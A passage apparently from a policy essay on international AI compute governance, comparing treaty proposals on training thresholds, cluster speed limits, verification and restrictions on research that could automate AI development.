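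Lowering the limit works only temporarily. If a dangerous model takes 10^25 FLOP to train today and the compute needed falls tenfold each year, it would take 10^22 FLOP after three years. The largest cluster that the draft leaves undeclared, with 16 H100s, could do that in about a week. The draft's research restrictions are meant to delay this. Barnett thinks regular interviews with researchers could help enforce such restrictions, but the interviews would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research.

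Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared also limit how fast a cluster may compute, to 10^19 or 10^20 FLOP a second. At the lower limit, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take at least 116 days, which leaves time for monthly checks and a six-day response. This lengthens the conversion time, so inspectors don't have to work faster. But after a year of tenfold progress, the equivalent run would take only 12 days, so the speed limit would need revising as well. The proposals also differ on how much training to allow. Four prohibit training above a limit, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and four set no such limit. The gap between the lowest and highest limits equals three years of progress at a factor of ten a year.

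*Verification for International AI Governance* forecasts that data center rules could become verifiable. This forecast is about checking compliance with whatever rule the parties choose, and they would still have to choose one that keeps up with the danger.

For research inside a compliant data center, the AI Futures Project's proposal meets the condition in principle, as long as nine-month-old models cannot sustain a fast recursion by themselves. Barnett's plan, which builds on the draft treaty, would instead prevent developers from training models that could automate AI research. People could keep running existing models because he does not consider them catastrophically dangerous. He thinks inspectors might find it prohibitively difficult to monitor how people ran a model that could automate AI research, even on small clusters, and that never training one would be far easier. Under his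 plan, the projects that most need a certificate would therefore not qualify for one.
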